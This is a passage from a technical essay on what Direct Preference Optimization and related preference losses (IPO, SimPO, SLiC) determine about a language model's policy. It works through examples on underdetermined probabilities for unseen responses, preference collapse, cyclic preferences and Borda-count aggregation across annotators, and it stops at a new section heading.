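Early stopping, which Azar and colleagues acknowledge as a standard remedy, leaves the optimum at infinity but ends training before the gap grows too large. This is practical with DPO because its gradient shrinks quickly as the gap grows. If training moved a single gap directly, at a speed equal to the slope of the loss, the gap would reach 2.2 after 10 units of time, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000. But every pair with one label follows the same path, whatever its $p$. The gap passes the honest value for $p=0.7$ after about 2 units and the honest value for $p=0.9$ after about 10, so no single stopping time is right for both. The final gap depends on the learning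 rate and the number of steps, so no fixed link can convert it into $p$.

The problem may matter less for the quality of the policy than the theory suggests. Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with six different losses for 20,000 steps each, over a range of penalty strengths $\beta$, and judged them with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. Quality rose and then fell as the policies moved away from their starting point, and the losses reached similar peaks at similar distances. The squared loss and a truncated version of it peaked at $\beta$ near 1, and most of the others at values closer to 10. The penalty strength and the stopping point therefore mattered more than the choice of loss. The experiment is good evidence that a tuned DPO run can match IPO on summaries, but it did not test whether the gaps matched any preference probability, and the peaks came from runs that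 stopped well short of an infinite gap.

The table gives each loss's best gap $d$ under forced choices, together with the link that recovers the preference probability from it.

| Loss | What the best gap reveals | Link from gap to $p$ | Best gap at $p=0.7$ | Best gap when the only label favours A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | $p$, as log-odds | $\sigma(d)$ | 0.85 | infinite |
| DPO with label smoothing $\varepsilon$ | $p$, if $\varepsilon$ is known | $\dfrac{\sigma(d)-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ | 0.66 ($\varepsilon=0.1$) | 2.20 ($\varepsilon=0.1$) |
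| Exponential | $p$, as half the log-odds | $\sigma(2d)$ | 0.42 | infinite |
| IPO (squared) | $p$, as $2p-1$ | $(1+d)/2$ | 0.40 | 1 |
| SimPO (logistic with target margin $\gamma$) | $p$, if $\gamma$ is known | $\dfrac{1+e^{d-\gamma}}{2+e^{d-\gamma}+e^{-d-\gamma}}$ | 1.43 ($\gamma=1$) | infinite |
| SLiC (hinge) | only the majority winner | none | 1 | any gap of at least 1 |

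## What a correct pairwise forecast leaves open about other responses

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.25. Annotators compare only A and B, and 70% of them pick A. With $\beta=1$, DPO's expected loss, measured in nats (natural-log units), is lowest when the policy makes A 7/3 times as probable as B. Two very different policies satisfy this condition.

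| | A | B | C | D | Expected DPO loss | Forecast that A beats B | Forecast that C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.611 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Second policy | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.611 | 0.70 | 0.87 |

Both policies correctly forecast the annotators' choice between A and B, but the first generates A or B half the time and the second only a tenth of the time. They also imply different probabilities that annotators would prefer C to A, a comparison no annotator made. DPO's loss is strictly proper for the label but not for the policy, because any policy with $\pi(A)=0.7m$ and $\pi(B)=0.3m$ minimises it, whatever the total $m$ (above 0 and at most 1) and however the remaining probability is split between C and D.

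Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this "likelihood underdetermination" in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. The reference policy does not remove it, because only the ratio of A's reference probability to B's enters the loss. A reference of (0.01, 0.01, 0.49, 0.49) would give both policies the same loss of 0.611. Switching to IPO, SimPO or the hinge loss on its own does not help either, because each also depends on the policy only through a gap between two scores.

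DPO's loss has the right optimum for A against B but gives no incentive towards particular probabilities for C and D. The linear loss in the rain example instead gives a wrong incentive, so fitting it more closely makes the forecast worse. Under DPO, the final probabilities of C and D depend on where training starts, how the model's parameters connect the responses, and which optimiser the developer uses. For example, suppose each response has its own logit (an unnormalised log-probability) and training starts at the reference. Gradient descent then raises A's logit and lowers B's by the same amount, and the probabilities of A, B, C and D end near (0.365, 0.157, 0.239, 0.239). A model with shared parameters can reach the same loss with quite different probabilities.

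Under the DPO loss, a model can reach high preference accuracy without becoming overconfident in preferred outputs, contrary to what *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues. The second policy has the best possible preference accuracy on this pair but gives the preferred response a probability of 0.07.

### Why supervised fine-tuning fixes the total

Now suppose that developers use SFT instead, and that 70% of the example responses are A and 30% are B. For a policy that gives A and B a total probability of $m$ in the ratio 7 to 3, the expected loss is

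$$-0.7\log(0.7m)-0.3\log(0.3m)=0.611-\log m.$$

The loss is 0.611 when $m=1$, 1.304 when $m=0.5$ and 2.913 when $m=0.1$. The 0.611 is the log loss for predicting which of A and B occurred, given that one of them did. The rest, $-\log m$, is the penalty for putting probability on responses other than A and B. In the four-response example, DPO's loss contains only the first of these two terms.

It may seem odd that SFT controls every response when it evaluates only the probability of the one that occurred. It can do so because probabilities must sum to one, so any probability given to C is unavailable to A and B. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, state the theorem that singles out log loss among local rules, which they credit to a 1979 paper by Bernardo. With more than two outcomes, a rule that uses only the outcome $y$ and its forecast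 probability $q_y$ is proper exactly when it has the form

$$a(y)-\lambda\log q_y,\qquad \lambda>0.$$

If $q$ minimises the expected value $\sum_y p_y\,s(q_y)$ of a smooth loss $s$, then moving a little probability from one outcome to another does not change the expected loss to first order. The product $p_y\,s'(q_y)$ must therefore be the same for every outcome. Properness requires the minimum to be at $q=p$, so $p_y\,s'(p_y)$ must be the same for any two probabilities that can occur in one distribution.

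With three or more outcomes, any two probabilities that sum to less than one can occur together, because the other outcomes can have the remaining probability. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 cannot occur together, but each can occur with 0.05. So $q\,s'(q)$ must be a constant, $-\lambda$, and integrating gives $s(q)=-\lambda\log q$ plus a constant.

With two outcomes, the probabilities are always $p$ and $1-p$, and the condition is only

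$$p\,s'(p)=(1-p)\,s'(1-p).$$

The squared loss $(1-q)^2$ is also strictly proper for a choice between two responses. Designers of preference losses can therefore choose among many strictly proper rules for such choices, but not when they score a whole response by its own probability.

A scoring rule can avoid Bernardo's restriction by using more than one probability at a time. Dawid and colleagues construct proper rules from small groups of outcomes, such as pairs. These rules depend only on the relative probabilities within each group, so the forecast needs to be known only up to a scale factor. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) describes a class of rules that likewise don't need the normalising constant of a density. In DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels, so it doesn't need to be computed either. Relative probabilities within pairs determine the whole forecast if the pairs link all the outcomes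 together, but here no pair links C or D to A or B, so the probabilities of C and D relative to those of A and B remain undetermined.

Dawid and colleagues give an example in which a statistician successfully estimates an outcome that never appears in the data. Someone catches a fish from a lake at random, tags it if it is new, puts it back, and repeats. The records give the number of fish caught once, twice and so on, but not the number never caught. The statistician assumes the number of catches per fish follows a Poisson distribution and uses a pairwise rule that omits the pair "never" and "once". With one such rule, the estimated mean number of catches per fish is the total number of catches of fish caught more than once, divided by the number of different fish caught.

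Suppose 100 catches include 70 different fish, 48 of them caught only once. The estimated mean number of catches per fish is (100 − 48)/70, or 0.74, which implies about 135 fish in the lake, including 65 that nobody caught. The estimate of 65 depends on the Poisson assumption, because the scoring rule has no term for uncaught fish. In preference training, the model's shared parameters connect seen and unseen responses, but there is no comparable theoretical reason to expect them to extrapolate correctly.

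### The penalty on unseen responses

DPO's derivation starts from an objective with a KL penalty over the entire policy, so it is not obvious how a loss with so much freedom comes out of it. Guo and colleagues trace the problem to a regulariser hidden inside the DPO loss. For one pair with preference probability $p$ and gap $d$, the expected loss can be rewritten as

$$-\left(p-\tfrac12\right)d+\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\tfrac12\,\Big\|\,\sigma(d)\right)+\log 2,$$

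where the KL divergence compares a fair coin with the model's forecast. At $p=0.7$ and the best gap, the three terms are −0.169, 0.087 and 0.693, which again sum to 0.611.

The first term, the optimiser, widens the gap in the direction annotators favour. If the two responses are independent draws from a sampling distribution $\mu$, this term averages to

$$-2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log\pi(y)\big],$$

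up to a constant, where $s(y)$ is the response's average win rate against draws from $\mu$, minus one half. The second term, the regulariser, pulls every gap toward zero and contains no preference labels. If $\mu$ gives every response positive probability, the regulariser is zero only when the policy equals the reference.

A dataset contains only a few responses to each prompt, so in practice the regulariser covers only the log-probability gaps between those responses. Going from the first policy in the table to the second multiplies the probabilities of A and B by one fifth. Their log-probability gap stays the same, and so does the regulariser. The optimiser is also unchanged, because the values of $s(y)$ average to zero and the changes in log-probability cancel. Guo and colleagues attribute the undetermined total probability of A and B to the truncated regulariser, which is fair, but the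 optimiser alone could not have determined that total either.

Since the regulariser needs no labels, a developer could in principle apply it to all responses, including unseen ones. Guo and colleagues prove that, at any optimum of the resulting loss, all unseen responses have the same ratio $C$ of policy probability to reference probability, and that a seen response has a ratio equal to $C$ if its average win rate is exactly one half, above $C$ if its win rate is higher, and below $C$ if it is lower.

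In the four-response example, suppose that the data come from independent draws of A and B, with ties when the two draws match, and that the full regulariser weights all four responses equally. If its coefficient $\alpha$ is 1, the only optimum is about (0.514, 0.080, 0.203, 0.203). This determines the probabilities of C and D, but it also raises the forecast that A beats B from 0.70 to 0.87, because the regulariser spreads its weight over many pairs and so restrains the gap between A and B less. Setting $\alpha$ to about 1.96 returns the forecast to 0.70. Restoring the regulariser therefore determines the policy, but it also changes how the gap relates to the preference probability.

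The theorem also assumes that an optimum exists. If every label in this example favours A, no optimum exists for any $\alpha$ up to 4/3, because the regulariser is too weak to stop the gap from growing. Language has far too many possible responses to sum over, so Guo and colleagues' practical method approximates the sum.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, reach a related result by changing the RLHF objective at the start. They remove the penalty on unseen responses, so that only the responses in the dataset contribute to it. For the KL penalty, each seen response at an optimum then satisfies

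$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)=\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the same for all of them. Subtracting this equation for two responses eliminates $\lambda$ and leaves exactly the reward difference from DPO's derivation. The truncated objective therefore leads to the same DPO loss as the full one, and minimising that loss gives no assurance that a policy is close to the reference on responses outside the data.

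The optima of the two objectives can be far apart. Under the truncated penalty, probability on unseen responses is free, so all of it goes to the unseen response with the highest reward, $r_{\max}$. This makes $\lambda$ equal to $r_{\max}$, and the seen responses get

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{e}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{r_{\max}-r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

If some unseen response has at least as high a reward as every seen one, each seen response ends with at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference probability. In the four-response example, if the better of C and D has the same reward as A, then A gets probability 0.092, B gets 0.039 and the better unseen response gets 0.869. The factor is $1/e$ because a seen response contributes $t\log t$ to the penalty, where $t$ is its probability relative to the reference, and $t\log t$ is lowest at $t=1/e$. Lowering the response's probability to that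 level reduces the truncated penalty, but under the full KL penalty the terms for unseen responses would offset the reduction.

Pipano and colleagues call the assumption about rewards mild, since a dataset typically contains two responses to a prompt and a better one very likely exists outside it. That seems right for most open-ended prompts, but less so for a question whose one short correct answer is already in the data. The bound applies only to optima of the truncated objective. The first policy in the table also minimises the DPO loss, and it gives A more probability than the reference did. The result therefore shows that the probability of seen responses can fall a lot under DPO's loss, but not that training must make it fall.

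### Optima with almost no probability on the chosen responses

The discussion so far has assumed that annotators disagree, which keeps the best gap finite. With one label per pair, the rejected response's probability goes to zero relative to the chosen one's. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) describes the optima in this case, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that every response has its own parameter. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum exactly when the probability of every rejected response goes to zero and every chosen response keeps some positive probability, however small.

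With $\beta=1$ and a reference that gives the chosen and rejected responses equal probability, a policy that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0009 has a loss of 0.001. A policy that gives them 0.001 and 0.000001, and puts nearly all the remaining probability on text outside the dataset, has the same loss. Fisch and colleagues stress that raising $\beta$ can change how fast training approaches such a policy but cannot rule it out. Collecting several labels per pair, or switching to IPO, would keep the gap between the two log-probabilities finite but would still not constrain the responses' total probability.

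The assumption of disjoint pairs matters because, if B loses to A but beats C, pushing B's probability to zero would make the loss on the second pair large. Fisch and colleagues argue that their setting is still fairly realistic, since datasets usually have one or a few annotations per example and models have billions of parameters. The assumption of a separate parameter for every response is harder to defend because language models share parameters across responses. One might hope that this sharing keeps the chosen responses probable.

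DPO can make the chosen response less likely even as it increases that response's probability relative to the rejected one. This can happen with a bag-of-words policy, which draws each word independently from a single distribution. Suppose the vocabulary is "good", "bad", "clear" and "answer", all equally likely at first, and annotators prefer "good clear answer" to "bad clear answer". DPO raises the logit of "good" and lowers that of "bad" by the same amount, but leaves the other two unchanged because those words appear in both responses. The probability of the chosen response starts at 0.016, rises to 0.021 when the two logits have each moved by 1, and falls to 0.002 when they have each moved by 3. At that point, "good good good" has a probability of 0.75.

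Fisch and colleagues prove more generally that an upper bound on the chosen response's probability falls throughout training, and that probability moves to strings made only of the words that best distinguish the two responses. A real language model conditions each word on the earlier ones, so it does not have to produce such repetitive strings. The example still shows that sharing parameters is not enough by itself.

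Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give a counterexample in which the model can represent only two reward functions. There are four responses, and the dataset contains $n$ comparisons between responses drawn from the reference. With $n=10$, the set-up is:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Other possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
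| $a_1$ | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| $a_3$ | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The two reward functions differ only on $a_1$ and $a_2$. Twenty draws miss both of these responses with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, and both functions then fit the data equally well. If the tie-break selects the wrong function, DPO's policy with $\beta=0.2$ gives $a_2$ a probability of 0.53, although the true reward of $a_2$ is zero. The probability of $a_0$ falls from 0.50 to 0.44 and that of $a_3$ from 0.40 to 0.03, so every response in the dataset becomes less likely. The average true reward drops from 0.30 under the reference to 0.22. If the tie-break selects the correct function instead, $a_1$ receives the probability of 0.53, and the average true reward is 0.75.

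Huang and colleagues emphasise that the fall comes from function approximation. The small model class makes the policy extrapolate from $a_0$ and $a_3$ to responses that nobody compared, just as the Poisson assumption extrapolates to uncaught fish. A better optimiser would not correct the mistake, because the wrong reward function already fits the observed comparisons perfectly. More data would help, because the outcome of comparing $a_1$ with another response is more likely under one reward function than the other. Huang and colleagues instead propose a stronger penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence, that limits how much probability an uncompared response can gain.

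A separately trained reward model can make the same mistake. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for RLHF. It proves that if PPO optimises a policy against a reward model fitted to the preference data, the resulting policy also minimises the DPO loss. Fitting the reward model in RLHF therefore leaves the scores of other responses just as open. Once the reward model is fixed, however, only one policy is optimal under the full KL penalty, and PPO can apply that penalty to responses the policy generates.

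*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) starts from the RLHF optimum for a reward $r^*$ and constructs a policy whose gap is larger by $2\beta\varepsilon$ and whose DPO loss is lower, so the RLHF optimum does not minimise the DPO loss. This is compatible with the result of Xu and colleagues, who let the reward model fit the recorded labels as closely as possible. A fixed, finite reward does not do that when the labels on a pair are unanimous, because a larger gap always fits them better.

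### Responses that the reference never produces

Xu and colleagues also claim that DPO can favour a response that has zero probability under the reference. In their example, the reference gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.5 each and $y_3$ zero, and the only data point is a comparison in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$. The DPO loss is $\log\big(1+(\pi(y_2)/\pi(y_1))^\beta\big)$, which is lowest whenever $\pi(y_2)=0$, so the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimises it. PPO's objective excludes this policy because any probability on $y_3$ makes the KL penalty infinite.

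Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, call the claim "false". They calculate how one pass of DPO training changes each response's probability:

$$\Delta\pi(y)=\gamma\,\pi(y)\Big(w(y)-\sum_{y'}w(y')\,\pi(y')\Big).$$

Here $w(y)$ measures how strongly the comparisons push up the response's logit, and $\gamma$ sets the step size. The change is proportional to $\pi(y)$, so a response with zero initial probability remains at zero. The calculation treats the response logits as nearly independent, with gradients of similar size. The conclusion holds only if training starts from the reference.

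Xu and colleagues describe the set of policies that minimise the loss, including (0.1, 0, 0.9). Ma and colleagues describe which policies gradient descent can reach from the reference, and that policy is not among them. Their theorem doesn't refute the counterexample, but it makes it irrelevant to training that starts from the reference. Huang and colleagues avoid the issue by defining DPO's objective as minus infinity for any policy that gives probability to responses the reference excludes.

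The dispute matters little for language models, because a softmax with finite logits gives every response a positive probability. If the reference gives $y_3$ a probability of $10^{-12}$ instead of zero, Xu and colleagues' policy still minimises the DPO loss, but Ma and colleagues' theorem no longer applies. Their update formula even allows the probability of $y_3$ to increase. A response outside the data has $w(y)=0$, so its probability increases whenever the sum in the formula is negative. With a single pair, this happens if the rejected response is more likely than the chosen one.

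RLHF no longer rules out this policy either, but its optimum makes $y_3$ nine times as likely as $y_1$ only if the reward model scores $y_3$ higher by about $29\beta$, or 2.9 at $\beta=0.1$. DPO's loss has no such requirement. In a small synthetic test by Xu and colleagues, DPO raised the probability of an unseen response with positive reference probability from 0.11 to 0.23. Ma and colleagues found no obvious problem of this kind in their own synthetic test.

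### When comparisons determine the whole policy

More comparisons can leave only one best policy in the four-response example. Suppose annotators also compare B with C and C with D, and split evenly both times. The best policy must then have A, B, C and D in the ratio 7 : 3 : 3 : 3, which gives (0.4375, 0.1875, 0.1875, 0.1875). Three comparisons are enough because they link all four responses. Annotators don't need to compare A with D, because the gap between them is the sum of the gaps for the three compared pairs.

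The same argument works for any number of responses. Responses to a prompt can be drawn as points, with a line between every two that annotators have compared. If the lines connect all the responses, and both outcomes have positive probability for each compared pair, the DPO loss has exactly one minimum. This holds even if annotators violate the Bradley–Terry model, because the loss is strictly convex in each gap and grows without limit as any compared gap does. If the responses fall into several unconnected groups, counting each response that nobody compared as its own group, the loss determines the ratios within each group but not how much probability each group receives.

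When each pair has only one label, the loss has a finite optimum only if no set of responses wins every comparison against the rest, even if comparisons connect all the responses. If one set does, the loss keeps falling as that set's advantage grows.

The published theorems use a stronger condition, which is that the sampling distribution gives every response positive probability. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, adopt it explicitly to avoid problems of identifiability. Under this condition, they show that IPO has the unique optimum

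$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{w(y)/\tau},$$

where $w(y)$ is here the response's average win rate against the sampling distribution. Fisch and colleagues prove a similar result for a squared loss that fits the policy's gaps to the differences in a known reward. If the comparisons cover all pairs of responses and the reward is finite, the minimiser is exactly the RLHF optimum.

A loss can have a unique optimum that is still a poor policy. Chen and colleagues construct preferences over $K$ responses with a clear best-to-worst order, yet IPO can rank the best response anywhere except last, depending on how often each response appears in the comparisons. DPO avoids this dependence if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, because a single policy can then match the preference probabilities for every pair.

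Language models sample from distributions with full support, so these theorems apply to an unlimited supply of comparisons, but not to an actual dataset. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token responses, and linking them all would take at least roughly that many comparisons. The expected loss also changes very little when the policy is wrong about rare responses. If the sampling distribution gives a group of responses a total probability of 0.001, only about 0.2% of pairs compare that group with the rest. A forecasting error that adds half a nat to the loss on each of those pairs raises the average loss by only 0.001 nats. A policy can therefore come very close to the unique minimum and still give the group far too much probability.

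## What the fitted policy represents when annotators disagree

As the earlier 70–30 example showed, a correct pairwise forecast does not make the policy copy the annotators' split. At $\beta=0.1$ and with an even reference, DPO's best policy writes A about 4,800 times as often as B. For any preference probability $p$ and any reference, the best gap sets the policy's odds to

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

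The developer chooses the exponent $1/\beta$, and the reference odds come from earlier training, so neither carries information about the annotators. The table gives A's share of the responses that are either A or B, for policies whose pairwise forecast is exactly right.

| Preference probability | $\beta$ | Share of A, even reference | Share of A, reference favours B nine to one |
|---|---|---|---|
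| 0.51 | 1 | 51% | 10% |
| 0.51 | 0.1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 98% | 86% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 70% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.8% |

The policy reproduces the annotators' split only when $\beta=1$ and the reference is even.

### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the policy almost entirely ignores the minority. They stress that even a reward model that represents the annotators perfectly leads to the distorted shares above, because the distortion comes from the KL penalty. DPO has the same optimum under the Bradley–Terry model, so it has the same problem.

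Their alternative is a policy that matches preferences, with $\pi(y)$ proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. For two responses this gives exactly the annotators' split. To find an objective with this optimum, they add an unknown term $R(\pi(y))$ to the reward and maximise the average of $r(y)+R(\pi(y))$. At the optimum, $r+R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)$ must be the same for every response. A matching policy has $r=\log\pi$ plus a constant, so

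$$R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)=-\log\pi+\text{constant},$$

and the solutions are

$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The two constants shift the objective by the same amount for every policy, so only $-\log\pi$ matters, and its average is the policy's entropy. The matching objective is therefore reward plus entropy, with an entropy coefficient of one and no reference policy.

Dropping the reference policy causes trouble in language because entropy treats every string as a separate option. If annotators prefer A to each of a thousand paraphrases of B 70% of the time, the matching policy writes A only 0.23% of the time. There are far more nonsense strings than paraphrases, and reward models are unreliable on nonsense. When Xiao and colleagues applied the objective directly to OPT-1.3B, a small language model, the perplexity of its text (a measure of unpredictability that is usually low for fluent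 text) rose above 2,300, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty. They then heavily penalised responses outside a set they treat as meaningful. This reduced the KL divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B, and from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B. The experiment compared the policies with the reward model, so it shows that the objective works roughly as derived, but not whether the policies matched people's preferences.

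One can also reject the goal of matching annotators' preferences. If 30% of annotators pick a wrong answer to a sum, a matching policy gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. Comparisons were supposed to solve this problem with misconceptions. Xiao and colleagues accept this objection and want matching only for prompts with no single correct answer. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) go further in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They argue that a trained policy is "a functional tool for decision-making" and that nobody should use it to represent collective preferences. On that view, odds of 4,800 to 1 are no worse than 7 to 3, provided that A is the better response.

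In the annotators' labels, a 70% majority on a matter of taste looks the same as a 70% majority on arithmetic. A training run normally has a single $\beta$, so DPO sharpens both majorities equally.

### Preferences that no single score can represent

So far the model could always reach the right forecast, but it cannot if annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.7. The three log-odds are 0.85 each and sum to 2.54 around this cycle. DPO's gaps must sum to zero, even with more data or a larger network, so the best forecast is 0.5 for every pair, and the expected loss is 0.693 instead of 0.611.

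Wills and colleagues turn this observation into a measure of how far preferences are from any Bradley–Terry model. Let $f^*(y,y')$ be the log-odds that annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$. The curl of three responses is the sum around their triangle,

$$\mathrm{curl}(y_1,y_2,y_3)=f^*(y_1,y_2)+f^*(y_2,y_3)+f^*(y_3,y_1),$$

and the triangle-curl $\mathcal{I}$ is the average of its square over three independent draws from the distribution that supplies the data. It is zero exactly when some Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences.

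Their main theorem bounds the excess loss, meaning the difference between the lowest expected loss that a class of score functions can reach and the lowest that any forecaster could reach. Let $s^*(y)$ be the average log-odds of $y$ against a random response, and write $\Delta_s$ for the gaps that a score function $s$ produces. Then

$$\text{excess loss}\;\le\;\frac18\,\inf_s\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_s-\Delta_{s^*})^2\big]+\frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}.$$

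The first term shrinks as the model becomes more flexible. The second depends only on the annotators. If all the probabilities involved, both true and forecast, lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, there is also a floor:

$$\text{excess loss}\;\ge\;\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,\mathcal{I}.$$

In the cycle, with the three responses equally likely, three draws are all different with probability 2/9, so the triangle-curl is $\tfrac29\times2.54^2\approx1.44$. The upper bound is 0.060 nats, and the lower bound, with $\delta$ just under 0.3, is 0.022. The true excess, including the third of pairs in which both draws are the same response, is 0.055, so the upper bound is fairly tight here.

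Preferences can have a clear order and still not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose annotators pick A over B, B over C and A over C with probability 0.7 each. The first two probabilities imply 0.84 for the third under Bradley–Terry, so the preferences have a curl of 0.85. DPO's best forecasts become 0.64, 0.64 and 0.76. All three are wrong, even though the loss is strictly proper, because the model cannot represent the true probabilities. Minimising the loss instead gives the forecasts within the model that have the lowest average KL divergence from the true probabilities, weighted by how often each pair occurs. The resulting increase in expected loss is small here, at most 0.007 nats by the upper bound.

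Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl on real datasets to future work, so its typical size remains unknown. Their theory also excludes unanimous preferences, whose log-odds are infinite.

### What DPO estimates when annotators have different tastes

A population of annotators can violate Bradley–Terry even when each person follows it perfectly, because an average of sigmoids is generally not the sigmoid of the average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, and Shirali and colleagues study this case. Both build on work by Siththaranjan and others (2023), who identified what the fitted scores then mean.

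A response's Borda count is its average win rate against responses drawn from the data distribution $\mu$. Setting the slope of DPO's expected loss to zero for the score of response $y$ gives

$$\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,\sigma\big(s(y)-s(y')\big)=\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,p(y\succ y'),$$

where $p(y\succ y')$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $y'$. The right-hand side is the Borda count of $y$. The left-hand side rises with $s(y)$, so the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as their Borda counts. For DPO the scores are log-ratios to the reference, and it is these ratios that follow the Borda order. The argument needs unlimited data, freely adjustable scores and independent draws for the two responses in a pair.

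Borda counts can disagree with how much people value the responses. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader, whose rewards for summaries are:

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium response has the lowest average reward, but DPO ranks it first because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. The sigmoid flattens strong preferences, so type 1's large advantage for long over medium counts as one nearly certain vote for long, which two mild votes for medium can outweigh.

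Medium summaries beat short ones only narrowly, and with $\beta=0.1$ and a uniform reference, DPO makes them 1.14 times as likely. A policy that maximised the average reward under the same KL penalty would instead make short summaries 28 times as likely as medium ones. DPO nonetheless gives the exact probability of a randomly chosen reader's vote for every pair.

No loss can recover average utility from anonymous votes, as a construction by Gölz and colleagues shows. Each user picks the first of two responses with probability $\sigma(k(u_1-u_2))$, where the utilities $u$ lie between 0 and 1 and $k$, here 5, sets how decisively people choose. About 20% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Every response then wins exactly half its comparisons against every other. If each user supplies a single comparison,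 the data have the same distribution whichever response is A, even though A's average utility is 0.20 and every other response's is 0.08.

Gölz and colleagues measure such losses by "distortion", the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. With one comparison per user and many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}},$$

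which is 2.53 at $k=5$. Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a policy that no rival within the same KL distance of the reference beats more than half the time. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this setting, do worse. Without a KL limit, their distortion is at most the square of the same expression, or 6.4 at $k=5$. With one, it can grow exponentially in $k$.

The exponential case requires a response C that is very common in the comparison data but that the reference policy almost never produces. Nearly all comparisons involving A or B are then against C. If a tiny group loves B, B can beat C slightly more often than A does, even though users on average value A far more. The fitted reward then wrongly ranks B above A. The KL limit keeps the policy away from C, so training favours B over A. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether this can happen when the comparison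 data come from the reference policy itself, as is common. Their bounds are for the worst case, so they are little guide to how much an ordinary DPO run loses.

The average reward can be recovered if every type of user labels every pair. The odds that they all pick A rather than all pick B are the product of their individual odds, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of their reward differences. Shirali and colleagues therefore train only on unanimous pairs and multiply the reward gap in the loss by the number of types. They prove that with more than three types, any direct loss that recovers the average reward must discard the pairs on which types disagree. In a test on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types who differed in their taste for length, the method raised the policy's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7% of test pairs.

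Average reward is itself a contestable goal, since it requires comparing how strongly different people feel. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that how to aggregate preferences is a social question. DPO does not avoid this choice, because a Borda ranking also aggregates preferences.

### How the choice of pairs changes the answer

A response's Borda count depends on which responses it is compared with. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of annotator assign three responses rewards of (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4). The second response has the highest average reward. DPO also ranks it first if the third response makes up 2% of the responses sampled for comparison and the other two are equally common. If the third response's share rises to 4%, DPO ranks the first response highest, even with unlimited data and unchanged preferences.

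To see how often this could matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for different groups of respondents from 19 Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They then checked whether changing how often each answer was sampled, without excluding any, could alter the Borda order of the answers. It could for 306 of 1,519 questions (20%), including 136 where the top answer could change. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the probability away from uniform sampling was enough. The surveys did not collect pairwise comparisons, so these figures depend on a model of how respondents would have compared the options.

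Sampling can also change how strongly a policy favours one response over another, even when it cannot change their order. Chen and colleagues prove this for IPO, whose optimum depends on average win rates even when annotators follow Bradley–Terry. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.7, B beats a weak response C with probability 0.95, the reference is uniform, and draws other than C are split evenly between A and B. With $\tau=0.1$, IPO makes A 1.6 times as likely as B if 90% of draws are C, but 6.2 times as likely if 10% are. DPO's ratio is the same in both cases.

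This matters when developers train in rounds and collect each round's pairs from the latest policy. As the policy improves, it samples good responses more often, which under IPO widens the gaps between those responses. Chen and colleagues show that if developers also update the reference too aggressively, the policy can collapse onto a few responses when preferences have a consistent order, or oscillate when preferences are cyclic. They find similar dynamics for DPO.

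### Models that cannot separate every pair

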